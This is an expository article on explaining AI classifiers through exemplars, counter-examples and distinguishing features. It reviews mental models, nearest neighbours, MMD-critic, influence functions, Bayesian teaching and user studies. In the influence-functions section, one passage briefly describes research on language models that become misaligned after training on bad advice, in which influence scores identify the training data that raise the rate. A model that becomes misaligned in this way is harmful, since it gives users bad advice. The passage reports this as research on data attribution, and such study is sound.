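# Explaining AI Models with Examples, Counter-Examples and Distinguishing Features

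## What a non-formal explanation is, and what it means to be wrong about a model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is AI research that tries to help people understand what an AI system does and why. Most of it develops algorithms that compute an explanation from the system, such as a score for each part of the input, a heat map over an image, or a list of rules. People also learn about a system in less technical ways, by looking at examples of what it does, encountering its mistakes, or being told what distinguishes one case from another. How well such cases can correct a false belief about an AI model depends on the model and on the person who holds the belief.

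Suppose a program that labels images of handwritten digits gets nearly all tidy zeros right, but often outputs "six" when the writer has left the loop open. A user who assumes that the program reads digits as people do will not expect these errors, because a person would easily recognise an oval with a small gap as a zero. In *Explicit Rule Learning*, Linja (2023) used such confusions, including 0 with 6, to test whether short rule cards help people predict a classifier's errors on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

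### Misconceptions, cases and rules

The user's *mental model* is the set of beliefs about how the classifier works that the user relies on to predict what it will do. This user's mental model gives the right prediction for the great majority of digits. But the belief that the classifier reads as people do is a *misconception*, a part of a mental model that yields wrong predictions in a recognisable class of cases, here the open zeros. A person who is merely ignorant, having never wondered what the classifier does with a crossed seven, has no prediction to be wrong about and will probably admit it. The user with the misconception answers at once and with confidence, so anyone explaining the classifier to this user has to correct the old belief as well as supply a new one.

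One way to explain a model non-formally is to show cases. An *exemplar* is an actual input shown with the model's output to illustrate how the model behaves, such as a closed zero labelled "zero" or an open zero labelled "six". A *counter-example* is an actual case in which the model does not do what a stated or supposed rule says it will. The open zero labelled "six" is an exemplar for anybody, but it is also a counter-example for people who expected "zero", so picking good counter-examples requires some idea of what the user believes. A *distinguishing feature* is a property that separates the cases given one output from those given another, which here is the gap in the loop.

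A *formal explanation* is a statement about a model in a fixed notation with a defined meaning. Examples are attribution scores, which assign a number to each pixel's contribution to the output, and a minimal set of pixel values that logically guarantees the output whatever the other pixels are. A *non-formal explanation* consists of cases, comparisons or plain remarks from which the reader must generalise. "The model often classifies an open zero as a six" looks like a rule but is non-formal, because it doesn't define how wide a gap makes a zero open or how frequent "often" is.

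"Non-formal" describes the explanation the reader receives, regardless of how it was produced. An algorithm may search tens of thousands of images for the five most instructive ones, but the explanation is still non-formal because the user gets five pictures and has to interpret them. A precise rule list is formal even if an engineer writes it by hand, without any explanation algorithm.

### The argument for starting from the user

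Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Non-algorithms for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use "non-algorithms" to mean methods, tools, interfaces and evaluations that help to develop or provide explanations for users. One example is their Cognitive Tutorial, which teaches people about a system much as a short course would. They say non-algorithms can add to algorithmic explanation and sometimes replace it. The term only partly overlaps with "non-formal". A checklist for evaluating explanations is a non-algorithm, but it doesn't explain a model by itself. The five pictures from the search program are a non-formal explanation, though an algorithm chose them.

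Most of the same group give the reasoning in more detail in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021). They say that XAI projects often begin with an assertion about good explanations, such as that they should be simple, and end with a program that implements it, without ever giving evidence that the assertion is right or that the program helps anyone. They also complain that newer work has often ignored more than forty years of research on explaining AI systems to their users, which began with expert systems and later included tutoring software. Their alternative begins with the user's task and what the user already understands. On this view, whether a sentence, picture or example is an explanation depends on the user and the task. A heat map explains the digit classifier to someone if it helps them understand the classifier better, but the same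 map may explain nothing to someone with a different job.

Mueller and colleagues also present a "self-explanation scorecard", which ranks the material a system can give users to help them explain it to themselves. Highlighted features such as heat maps are near the bottom, just below examples of success. Descriptions of the mechanism and displays of the system's decision rules rank higher, followed by failures, then comparisons, and at the top, diagnoses of why the failures happen. For the digit classifier, a zero mislabelled as a six ranks above a printout of decision rules, and the remark that the gap caused the error ranks above both. Material ranks higher if it supports more complex reasoning. The ranking is informed opinion rather than a finding, and they say it does not settle which kind of material will work best in a given case. They also warn that examples picked at random may not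 help at all.

*Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, 2023) adds that contrasts may be useful only to people who already have a mental model of the system's typical behaviour. Users need to know what correct behaviour looks like before they can make sense of failures. Otherwise, the failures frustrate them and make them distrust the system. A newcomer who sees only mislabelled zeros could reasonably conclude that the classifier is broken.

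Part of the support for this position comes from research on how people explain things to each other. In *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things to Others*, Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) studied 73 cases of explaining, with a particular interest in complex systems and technologies, and developed two models. Local explaining addresses why a device acted in a surprising way ("why did it call this zero a six?"). Global explaining addresses how the device works ("how does it recognise digits at all?"). Hoffman and colleagues report that the two often overlapped, with global explanations using particular instances to illustrate a principle and local ones including some generalisation about a class of instances. They also reject the "spoon feeding" picture, in which an explainer delivers a finished explanation to a passive learner, since learners deliberately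 try to work things out for themselves. These cases are good evidence of what explainers do, but weaker evidence that the same methods are the best way to teach somebody about a neural network, which fails in ways that few human explainers have had to deal with.

Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2026), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, start from the observation that people have long used explanations to learn, and apply theories of learning to what XAI should explain and why.

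### Wittgenstein on giving examples

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argues that giving examples is a proper way to explain a concept, not a substitute for a missing definition. *Aphorism 70-75 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, by Shawver, reproduces the passage with a commentary. Wittgenstein discusses the word "game", whose edges are blurred, and imagines someone objecting that a blurred concept is no concept at all. He replies in section 71 that a person in a city square can say "Stand roughly there", with a wave of the hand, and make sense without drawing any boundary. People explain what a game is in the same way, by giving examples and intending the listener to take them in a particular way. The listener has to go on and use the examples, without having to spot a common essence that the teacher was unable to express. So giving examples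 is "not an indirect means of explaining", and a general definition is no safer, because people can misunderstand that too.

Wittgenstein's remark that definitions can be misunderstood also applies to AI, since attribution scores have a defined meaning and readers can still misinterpret them. The rest of his argument applies less well, because nobody has an exact definition of "game", whereas a classifier's weights fix a label for every possible image. The existence of something exact doesn't necessarily make examples second best, because no user can predict anything from a table of weights, and any statement short enough to read will either leave things out or need interpreting itself. Wittgenstein's argument rebuts the claim that examples are inherently defective, but it gives no reason to think that a given set of examples will teach a given user anything.

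He also gives a reason to be cautious with examples. In section 73 he asks what shape a sample of the colour green should have, since a rectangular one could be taken as a sample of a green rectangle. A single open zero with the label "six" has the same problem. The user could take it to be about gaps, thick strokes or slanted handwriting, and can't tell from the picture which is meant.

### Where misconceptions come from

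People tend to project their own judgement onto a model. Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, gave the name "cognitive anthropomorphism" to the expectation that an AI system's intelligence is of the same nature as human intelligence, and described how image classifiers of the time did not meet this expectation. People recognise an object from a line drawing, or when it is rotated or placed against an odd background, but all of these changes affected the classifiers. The labels created a subtler mismatch. Many classifiers were trained on a set of 1,000 categories that included more than a hundred types of dog but no plain "dog". Such a classifier would label an unfamiliar dog as a particular breed, and a person who heard "Chesapeake Bay Retriever" would credit it with a precision it did not have, because a human who names a breed usually knows something about breeds.

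Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned belief projection into a theory with numbers in it. When people lack specific information about how another agent decides, they assume that it decides as they would, and on this theory they treat an AI system the same way. If they then see an explanation, they compare it with the explanation they would have given themselves. The theory puts this as Bayes' rule:

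P(c | e, x) ∝ p(e | c, x) · P(c | x)

Here x is an image, c is a label the AI might give it, and e is a heat map of the regions that influenced the AI. P(c | x) is what the person expects before seeing any explanation, and it reflects the projection. p(e | c, x) is how likely the person would be to offer that heat map in support of label c, and it falls exponentially as the map departs from the one the person would have drawn. Multiplying the two, and scaling the results to sum to one over the possible labels, gives the person's belief after seeing the map.

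To test this, they took 89 photographs, of which a neural network had labelled 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants had to guess whether the network had given the true label or a rival. Without any explanation, they guessed the true label on 73% of trials, more than twice as often as the network had given it. That figure alone does not prove projection, because on pictures that people find easy, a person who projects and a person who merely thinks AI is accurate will make the same guess. Better evidence comes from the full theory, which used heat maps that other participants had drawn by hand. It predicted the answers of people who saw the network's own heat maps more accurately than the initial expectations did (the correlation across images was 0.86). Seeing the network's heat maps raised the match between people's guesses and the network's output by about 14 percentage points on the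 network's errors, where projection had misled people, and lowered it by about 3 points where the network was right.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models people who delegate choices to generative AI, and separates two mistakes that "projection" can refer to. In anthropomorphic projection, people don't fully allow for how the AI's choices differ from human ones. In self-projection, they expect the AI to share their own individual preferences. A parameter r measures how far a person anticipates the AI's bias, and a parameter ρ measures how far they project their own type. Correct beliefs have r = 1 and ρ = 0, and a person can be wrong on one parameter and right on the other. The two mistakes are hard to tell apart with handwritten digits, because nearly everyone agrees about what a zero looks like. In matters of taste or risk they can lead to different expectations,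 and an example that corrects one mistake may not correct the other.

Misconceptions also come from early experience with the system. Somebody who watches the classifier get twenty tidy zeros right will conclude that it can read zeros. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this kind of generalisation using 18,972 responses to questions from 79 tasks. Respondents estimated how likely a large language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then gave a new estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. When they did, the changes followed patterns that a fairly small language model could learn to predict, so people seem to generalise in consistent ways.

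Those habits fit human expertise, but an AI system's abilities need not follow the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who infers that it can do all mathematics will give it problems that it gets wrong, and may end up worse off than with a weaker model that can obviously do only arithmetic. They found something similar with the models of 2024. When the stakes were high, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because short interactions had left people overconfident. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, also found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after observing evidence to the contrary. Showing people a counter-example may therefore not be enough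 to change what they expect of a model.

The explanation itself can be a source of error. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that an explanation's success depends on what the listener takes away from it as well as on what it contains. Their running example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera made the software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, the car went too fast, and a bump that nobody could have observed threw it off the road. A full account includes how the software represented the sign, what caused it to do so (the debris), and what contributed to the crash without affecting the representation (the bump). Listeners guess at any missing part, often by imagining a human in the machine's place. If the explanation omits the debris, a listener may conclude that the software cannot read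 signs. With the digit classifier, a heat map that lights up around the gap doesn't show whether the gap counted for or against "six", and a user may well assume that "it noticed that the loop was nearly closed, as I did".

Jacovi and colleagues consider an explanation successful if the listener's mental model is coherent, meaning that further observations of the system do not contradict it. The mental model does not have to be true. By this standard, a user's belief that the classifier reads as people do counts as a success until someone shows the user an open zero. They accept that coherence depends on how hard one has looked, and they treat a contradiction as the next step in explaining, since the listener can then revise the mental model. The choice of cases is therefore very important, because a user can go through hundreds that never test the misconception and keep the same belief,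 which now seems well supported.

### How researchers measure a mental model

The most direct test is *forward simulation*, in which a person predicts the model's output on new inputs. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017) describes two early versions using Vicki, a program that answers questions about images. In one, people predicted whether Vicki would succeed or fail, and in the other, they predicted its exact answer out of a thousand possible ones. The result depends heavily on the choice of inputs. If the digit classifier is right on 98 images in 100, a user who always predicts the digit a person would read will score 98% despite their misconception. Only a test with many open zeros will reveal the false belief.

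Users usually want to know when to accept an output, though, rather than how to predict it. Two other measures come closer to that goal. *Error detection* is whether a person notices that a particular output is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* is following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Scoring well requires both, because a person could avoid missing any errors by overriding every output.

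*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) builds this trade-off into a game. Its 45 participants heard French sentences and saw a machine's English translation. For each sentence, they could accept the translation or replace it with a professional one. A separate program then tried to answer a question from the resulting text. Participants earned up to 12 points for a correct answer, minus a deduction for each sentence replaced, and lost 6 points if they missed the crucial error. The best strategy was to replace only the sentence that would cause the wrong answer, so the score reflects how well a participant knows where the translator fails.

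Participants with fluent or intermediate French improved over the 16 questions. Those with basic French did not, and tended to buy more translations to avoid the penalty. People learned quickly from incomplete or unnatural English, which is visible on the surface. They hardly learned that the system did worse on sport than on science, even though they knew that every passage would be about one or the other. The results for participants who also saw highlights on the probable errors show why one measure is not enough. Highlights raised the share of correct answers to 70%, from about 65% without help, but lowered the average final score from 46.9 to 38.5, because participants often paid to replace the highlighted text. A transcript of the French speech raised accuracy less, to 68%, but gave the best average score, 49.8. With 15 people in each condition, the exact figures deserve little weight,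 but the difference between the effects on accuracy and score follows from behaviour that the researchers could observe directly.

Highlights may also fail to improve *unaided skill afterwards*, meaning what a person can do once the explanation is gone. Someone who has clicked on every highlight may have learned nothing about French speech or the translator, and would then do no better than before on a text without highlights. An explanation can improve decisions while it is on the screen without changing the person's mental model.

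The easiest measure to collect is *self-rated understanding*, where researchers ask people how well they understand the system, often together with how satisfied they are or how much they trust it. These ratings can disagree with all the other measures. Mueller and colleagues point to the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's overconfidence about how well they understand complex systems, and warn that more explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving understanding. Misconceptions add to the problem, because a user who believes that the classifier reads as people do has an answer for every digit, notices no gap in their knowledge, and will honestly report a high level of understanding.

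Knowing how a system works does not always help people catch its errors. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI writing assistant designed to put a language error into two of every five suggestions. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a longer one that also covered how it generates suggestions. The second group did better on questions about the mechanism and rated the assistant easier to use, but their letters contained more grammar, spelling and punctuation errors, and they accepted more faulty suggestions for the length of their letters.

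The researchers suspect overtrust, but the evidence is thin. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and a pilot with eight people had the opposite result. The group with the longer video also had fewer native speakers of English (42% against 67%), although a check found no effect of native language. A simpler possible explanation is that knowing how the assistant produces its suggestions, which the extra part of the video covered, gives a writer no particular help in spotting a wrong verb ending.

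## Exemplars: choosing cases that show how a model behaves

MNIST contains 70,000 images of handwritten digits, but few users will study more than a handful. Anyone explaining a digit classifier with exemplars therefore has to choose which images to show, and the right choice depends on what the user wants to know. A user puzzled by a single output needs cases that bear on that output, while one who wants a general idea of what the classifier calls a "six" needs cases that represent many others. Researchers have developed algorithms that select exemplars for such aims.

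### Nearest neighbours

The simplest procedure picks the training cases most similar to the input that needs explaining. Everything then depends on how it measures similarity. Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly, because moving a digit slightly to the left changes many of the pixels and hardly changes the digit. But a neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, its *features*, before it assigns a label. Images with similar features go into the network's last step looking much the same, whether or not a person sees a resemblance. If φ(x) is the list of features for image x, the nearest neighbour is the training image xᵢ with the smallest distance

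‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖

Some features have almost no effect on the label, so Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, used a "twin system", which pairs the network with a program that looks up similar stored cases. One version of the method multiplies each feature by its weight in the final classification before measuring distance, so the neighbours it finds resemble the case being explained in the features that decided its label.

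*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) includes an example in which the network labels a six as "zero", and the neighbours are training zeros that look like sixes. These neighbours give the user a plausible explanation of where the error came from. They can also make the label look more reasonable than it is, since a neighbour by definition resembles the input.

### Prototypes and criticisms

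A *prototype* is a case that is typical of a large group. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, argued that prototypes alone give people too tidy a picture, and that people also need *criticisms*, which are cases that the prototypes fail to represent. Their method, MMD-critic, finds both. It relies on a similarity function k(x, x′), which equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. Jitkrittum (2017), in journal-club slides on the paper, writes out the score of a set S of prototypes drawn from n images:

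J(S) = (2 / n|S|) Σᵢ Σⱼ∈S k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1 / |S|²) Σᵢ∈S Σⱼ∈S k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first term is high when the prototypes are similar to many images in the collection. The second term lowers the score when the prototypes are similar to each other, so five nearly identical sixes score worse than five sixes in different styles. The program starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the image that raises the score most. Under certain conditions on k, this method is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score.

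To find criticisms, the program compares how crowded the data are around an image with how crowded the prototypes are there:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/|S|) Σⱼ∈S k(x, xⱼ)

A large positive value of f means that the prototypes underrepresent a region with many images, and a large negative value means that they overrepresent a sparse one. The method chooses the images where f is furthest from zero as criticisms, while also favoring variety. For photographs of two dog breeds, it chose a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes.

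MMD-critic summarises a collection of images but does not by itself explain a model. To use it on the digit classifier, one could run it on all the images the classifier labels "six". The prototypes would be ordinary sixes, and some of the criticisms might be open zeros.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea in a small pilot study, in which people sorted new animal photographs into one of six groups. They got 87.5% right with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with randomly chosen images and 56% with the full set of images. They took about 1.4 minutes per question with prototypes and criticisms, compared with 1.0 with prototypes alone. The study had only four participants, which Jitkrittum also queried, and their scores varied so widely that the gap between 75% and 87.5% is little evidence that criticisms help. Participants also didn't have to predict a model's mistakes.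 The results better support the claim that a few well-chosen images can be at least as useful as a large unsorted set.

### Training examples that influenced the output

A neighbour resembles the input but may not have influenced the output. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) instead asked what the model would have done if a particular training example had been missing. Deleting the example, retraining the model and comparing the results would answer this, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out that this is usually infeasible because every example would need its own round of training.

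Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the answer without retraining. They work out how the model's parameters would shift if one training example counted for slightly more, and then how that shift would change the output in question. Putting together the two steps given in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), the score of training example zᵢ for an output on input x is

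score(zᵢ, x) = ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

L is the loss, which measures how far the model is from giving a certain label with full confidence. For x, that label is the one the model predicted. The gradient ∇L(zᵢ) describes how the loss on the training example changes as each parameter changes. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and multiplying by its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain the parameters. Removing an example with a positive score would make the model less confident in its output, and removing one with a negative score would make it more confident. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), negative scores can arise when the model treats a training example as similar to the input but the example has a different label. If the classifier calls an open zero "six", such examples would include open zeros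 correctly labelled "zero".

The highest-scoring examples are often poor explanations. *RelatIF* (2020) reports that the same few training examples often scored highest for many different inputs, and that the top example could be an outlier. An odd image that affects the whole model will affect each output a little, but showing it to a user doesn't explain any specific output. *RelatIF* therefore limits how much an example may affect the whole model and selects the examples that most affect the prediction within that limit. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores sets of examples by how much more uncertain the model would become about the input without them. This score favours varied sets and gives examples credit for reducing uncertainty rather than for being mislabelled.

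Even a correct ranking leaves the reader to work out what the top examples have in common. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studied language models that become misaligned after training on bad advice, and used influence scores to find the training examples that raised or lowered the rate of misalignment. Training on the selected data changed the rate in the expected direction, but the researchers could not convincingly explain what made those examples special. Wrongness and assertiveness correlated somewhat with influence, yet choosing data by those qualities worked less well than choosing by the scores. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that explanation is the distinctive use of such methods, because they offer a way to learn why some data work better than others. The specialists in the bad-advice study had the right examples and still could not explain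 their influence, so an ordinary user shown three pictures may not be able to explain them either.

### Bayesian teaching

A good teacher picks examples with the pupil's current beliefs in mind. *Bayesian teaching* turns this into a calculation. The teacher has a model of the learner, works out what the learner would conclude from each possible set of cases, and prefers the sets that lead to the right conclusion:

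P_T(cases | rule) ∝ P_L(rule | cases)

P_L is the learner's degree of belief in the true rule after seeing the cases, and P_T is the probability that the teacher chooses those cases.

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the model outputs "yes" for everything above some cut-off and "no" for everything below it. The cut-off could be in any of the nine gaps between neighbouring numbers, and the learner considers all nine equally likely. The true cut-off is between 6 and 7. If the teacher shows that 1 gets "no" and 10 gets "yes", all nine cut-offs remain possible, and the learner's belief in the true one stays at 1/9. Showing that 6 gets "no" and 7 gets "yes" leaves only the true cut-off. A "no" at a and a "yes" at b leave b − a possibilities, so typical members of each group, such as 3 and 8, leave five. The formula implies that a teacher should be nine times as likely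 to choose the pair 6 and 7 as the pair 1 and 10.

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, applied the method to an image classifier. The group included Tomas Folke and Patrick Shafto, who later helped to write the theory of belief projection described above. For each target image, the learner has to guess which of two labels the classifier gave, after seeing two example images from each category. Here the thing to be taught is a single label rather than a rule:

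P_T(τ | y\*, d\*) ∝ f_L(y\* | d\*, τ)

d\* is the target image, y\* is the classifier's label for it, and τ is a set of four examples. f_L is the probability that a simulated learner would choose y\* after seeing them. It compares how well the target fits with the two examples from the classifier's category and how well it fits with the two from the alternative. There were around 100 billion possible sets of four for a given pair of categories, so the researchers searched a sample of about a million.

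Their simulated learner was a neural network with nearly the same design as the classifier, chosen because networks of that type predict human labels well. But the simulated learner started with no bias toward either label, whereas the people in the experiment strongly expected the classifier to be right. The method therefore chose examples for a learner that lacked the misconception the examples were meant to correct.

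### Why any set of cases fits many rules

In the number example, two cases were enough only because the learner assumed a single cut-off. Without that assumption, a learner has to consider every way of assigning "yes" or "no" to ten numbers, which makes 1,024 rules. Any two cases leave 256 of them, so 6 and 7 are no more informative than 1 and 10. "No" to 6 and "yes" to 7 fits a cut-off, but it also fits "yes to odd numbers" and "yes to prime numbers". Adding a "yes" to 8 rules out both of those, but "yes to 7 and 8 only" still fits. The learner needs all ten cases to be sure of the rule, and showing a user every possible case is impossible when the cases are images.

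A finite set of cases is compatible with many rules, a problem philosophers call *underdetermination*. The same problem arises with a single case, such as Wittgenstein's green sample. People can still infer a rule because they bring assumptions about which rules are plausible. This works well if the model's rule is among those they find plausible. But a misconception about a model is often such an assumption, for instance that the shape of a digit matters and the thickness of the pen stroke does not. The learner will then fit every new case into the wrong family of rules for as long as the cases are compatible with it.

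Telling the learner that there is one cut-off, with "no" below it and "yes" above, rules out 1,015 of the 1,024 rules before the learner has seen any cases, which is more than any pair of cases could rule out. The two cases on either side of the cut-off then show which of the remaining nine rules is correct.

### What people learned from examples

Most experiments on exemplars date from 2019 to 2022 and used image classifiers that were simple even for their time. They provide little evidence about today's models, but still provide some about how people use examples.

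Yang and colleagues asked 631 people to guess how a classifier had labelled 150 photographs, 100 of which it had got wrong. In one trial, people saw a photograph of a barn and chose between "barn" and "flagpole". Without explanations, people guessed the classifier's label correctly 49.8% of the time. They were right on 85% of the photographs it had labelled correctly but only 33% of those it had got wrong, as we would expect if they assumed it would label photographs as they would. People who were given well-chosen examples and heat maps were right 55.0% of the time overall. Their score rose to 44% on the classifier's errors and fell to 79% on the photographs it had labelled correctly.

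The examples did not account for the better detection of errors. People who had seen examples did not differ significantly from those who had not, either on the classifier's errors or on its correct outputs. Among those who saw examples, the sets chosen by Bayesian teaching beat the "random" ones, but only where the classifier was right. This comparison slightly favours the method, because the random sets covered the whole range of predicted helpfulness and so included some that misled the simulated learner. Part of the gap may therefore reflect harm from bad examples. The examples helped most with unfamiliar categories that the classifier had labelled correctly, where people probably learned what the categories looked like, which is useful but does not correct a false belief about the classifier.

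A study of nearest neighbours looks more encouraging at first sight. In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label a picture as about baseball, and told them the classifier's answer after each prediction. Participants completed three rounds of 20 pictures, and in the last two, one group also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours. In the final round, this group averaged 14.3 correct predictions, compared with 12.8 for the group without neighbours.

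However, the classifier was right on 14 pictures in every round, so a participant who always predicted the correct label would have scored 14. People who saw the neighbours scored about that, while people who didn't see them scored lower, presumably because they tried to guess which pictures the classifier would get wrong and guessed badly. How much the neighbours helped with a picture depended on how many of them matched the classifier's answer. The researchers had also found the neighbours by compressing 4,096 features into a two-dimensional map, which can put pictures side by side that are far apart in the original features, so better neighbours might have helped more.

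The participants also had to say whether each picture was really about baseball. In the first round, the group that would later see neighbours got 98.9% of these right. Once the neighbours appeared, that group's accuracy fell to 92.4% and then rose to 93.4%, while the other group stayed at about 98%. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to "mechanomorphize" themselves, classifying the pictures more as the machine did. This is the reverse of projection, and it is a problem if the user's job is to catch the machine's mistakes. The study's design may explain part of the drop, since the researchers chose many pictures whose neighbours belonged to the other category, and seeing four baseball photographs below a doubtful picture gives a person some reason to reconsider it.

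The digit experiments by Kenny, Ford and Keane's group suggest something similar. In the two experiments Ford and colleagues reported in 2020, 349 people rated how correct a classifier's labels were on a scale from 1 to 5. Some saw three nearest neighbours with each digit, and others saw three unrelated digits. The neighbours made no difference to the ratings of correct labels, but they raised the average rating of wrong labels from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. Kenny and colleagues likewise concluded in 2021 that explanations affected only how people perceived errors.

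These are small shifts at the bottom of the scale, and people still recognised the errors as errors. Someone who sees that the training data included zeros shaped like sixes has learned something true about the classifier, and might rate the label slightly higher because it is consistent with that training. We can't tell from the rating whether people understood the error in this way or were excusing it. The examples did not affect trust in the system, which depended on how many errors people saw. In the first experiment, people trusted a classifier that was wrong on 30% or 60% of the items much less than one that was wrong on 3%, whether or not they were shown neighbours.

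Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, found that examples could change people's opinion of a system. They studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a program tries to recognise users' drawings. After a failure, some users saw typical drawings of the thing they had meant to draw ("normative" examples), and some saw similar-looking drawings of other things ("comparative" examples). Those who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples did not always have this effect, possibly because they exposed the program's limitations. Users were reporting how well they felt they understood the program just after it had failed, so a higher opinion of it is not obviously an improvement, and the comparative examples may have given them a more accurate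 picture.

Neighbours are harder to use for people who don't know the subject. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 English speakers a classifier's labels for familiar digits and for digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India, each with three neighbours. The participants identified 77% of the errors on familiar digits but only 43% on Kannada ones. They didn't know how much a Kannada digit can vary, so they could not tell whether an odd-looking one still belonged to its category. The neighbours did not make up for this missing knowledge. Everyone saw neighbours, so the experiment did not test whether people would have done worse without them.

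Three years later, the same researchers changed which examples people saw. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), Ford and Keane start from a prototype P for each category, which they make by taking the median value of every pixel across its training images. They then use two feature-attribution methods to find regions M¹ to Mᵏ that matter for the category, and rank each candidate example N by

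L = ρ Σᵢ ‖Mⁱ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

Here ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so that only differences inside the important regions count, and ρ is a constant. The three candidates with the lowest L become the explanation. The input affects this formula only through the label the model gave it, so the method in effect shows what digits with that label normally look like, rather than which digits resemble the input. A wrong label should stand out because the input looks unlike the examples.

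The model's errors stood out more with the new examples in a study with 98 people and Kannada digits. People shown these examples rated the errors as less correct than people shown ordinary neighbours did (2.49 against 2.83 out of 5), while the two groups rated the correct labels about the same. The group with the new examples also judged more labels correctly (70% against 65%) and took less time per item (12.9 seconds against 15.7). They did not find the examples more helpful, and they were no more trusting or satisfied. Ford and Keane think this may be a good thing, because people got better at judging the model without trusting it more in a subject they didn't know. The study had no group without examples, so it shows which kind is better but not how much either adds.

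### Dodge's case against case-based explanation

Dodge (2022), who had built case-based explanations, argues in *Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* that designers should usually avoid explaining a decision by showing similar training cases. Dodge makes one exception, for k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which decide by looking up the k most similar stored cases. For any other model, Dodge considers the explanation unsound because it implies a mechanism that the model doesn't have.

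Dodge's first point is that users seem to dislike case-based explanations. Binns and colleagues compared four styles of explanation for automated decisions about people, and case-based explanations did worst. Dodge's own team found the same for predictions of reoffending. One participant objected that the program had compared the defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom barely half had reoffended. Dodge also cites van der Waa and colleagues, who found that examples persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong and did not improve their performance.

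Participants responded more favourably to cases in *Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, 2023). The 89 participants read predictions about whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit, each with the most similar past case, and on the whole rated the explanations favourably. Most of them had a scientific or technical background, and the predictions didn't affect anyone's liberty. More importantly, the system actually used past cases to make its predictions, so the study falls within Dodge's exception. It refutes the general claim that people dislike cases, but it doesn't show that cases are a good way to explain a neural network. Whether people like an explanation is weak evidence either way, since Ford and Keane's better examples were rated no higher.

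Dodge also argues that the same distance between two cases can mean different things, depending on whether the model's decision changes between them. In the example of the numbers from 1 to 10, the step from 6 to 7 changes the answer, while the step from 2 to 3 does not. Dodge adds that the data often lack features that matter, such as a driver's tolerance for risk in an insurance decision, so people who look alike in the records may differ in reality. The missing features are a serious problem for justifying the decision, but less of a problem for explaining the model, which doesn't have those features either. If the model treats two drivers as alike because it has no data on their attitude to risk, a pair of cases can show this.

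The charge of unsoundness is harder to answer. Dodge's team found that for 16% of their test cases, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the outcome that the model predicted. In those cases, the examples were in effect evidence against the model's decision. Dodge calls the general strategy "proof-by-example", a known fallacy, and says that a few cases are too weak to establish that a system is fit for its purpose. That is right, and it applies to any designer who presents three neighbours as a justification. But a user who wants to predict what the model will do only needs evidence that makes their expectations more accurate, not a proof. The twin systems and influence scores also answer part of the objection, since they select cases by the network's own features or by an estimate of what caused the output. They are still approximations, and a user would be wrong to treat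 three neighbours as the whole of the model's reasoning.

Dodge's last complaint is that the training data may be unavailable, too large to search or private, and that even anonymous cases can identify people. This rules out influence-based examples in many settings, but not exemplars in general, because anyone who can run a model can give it new inputs that contain nobody's private data and show its outputs.

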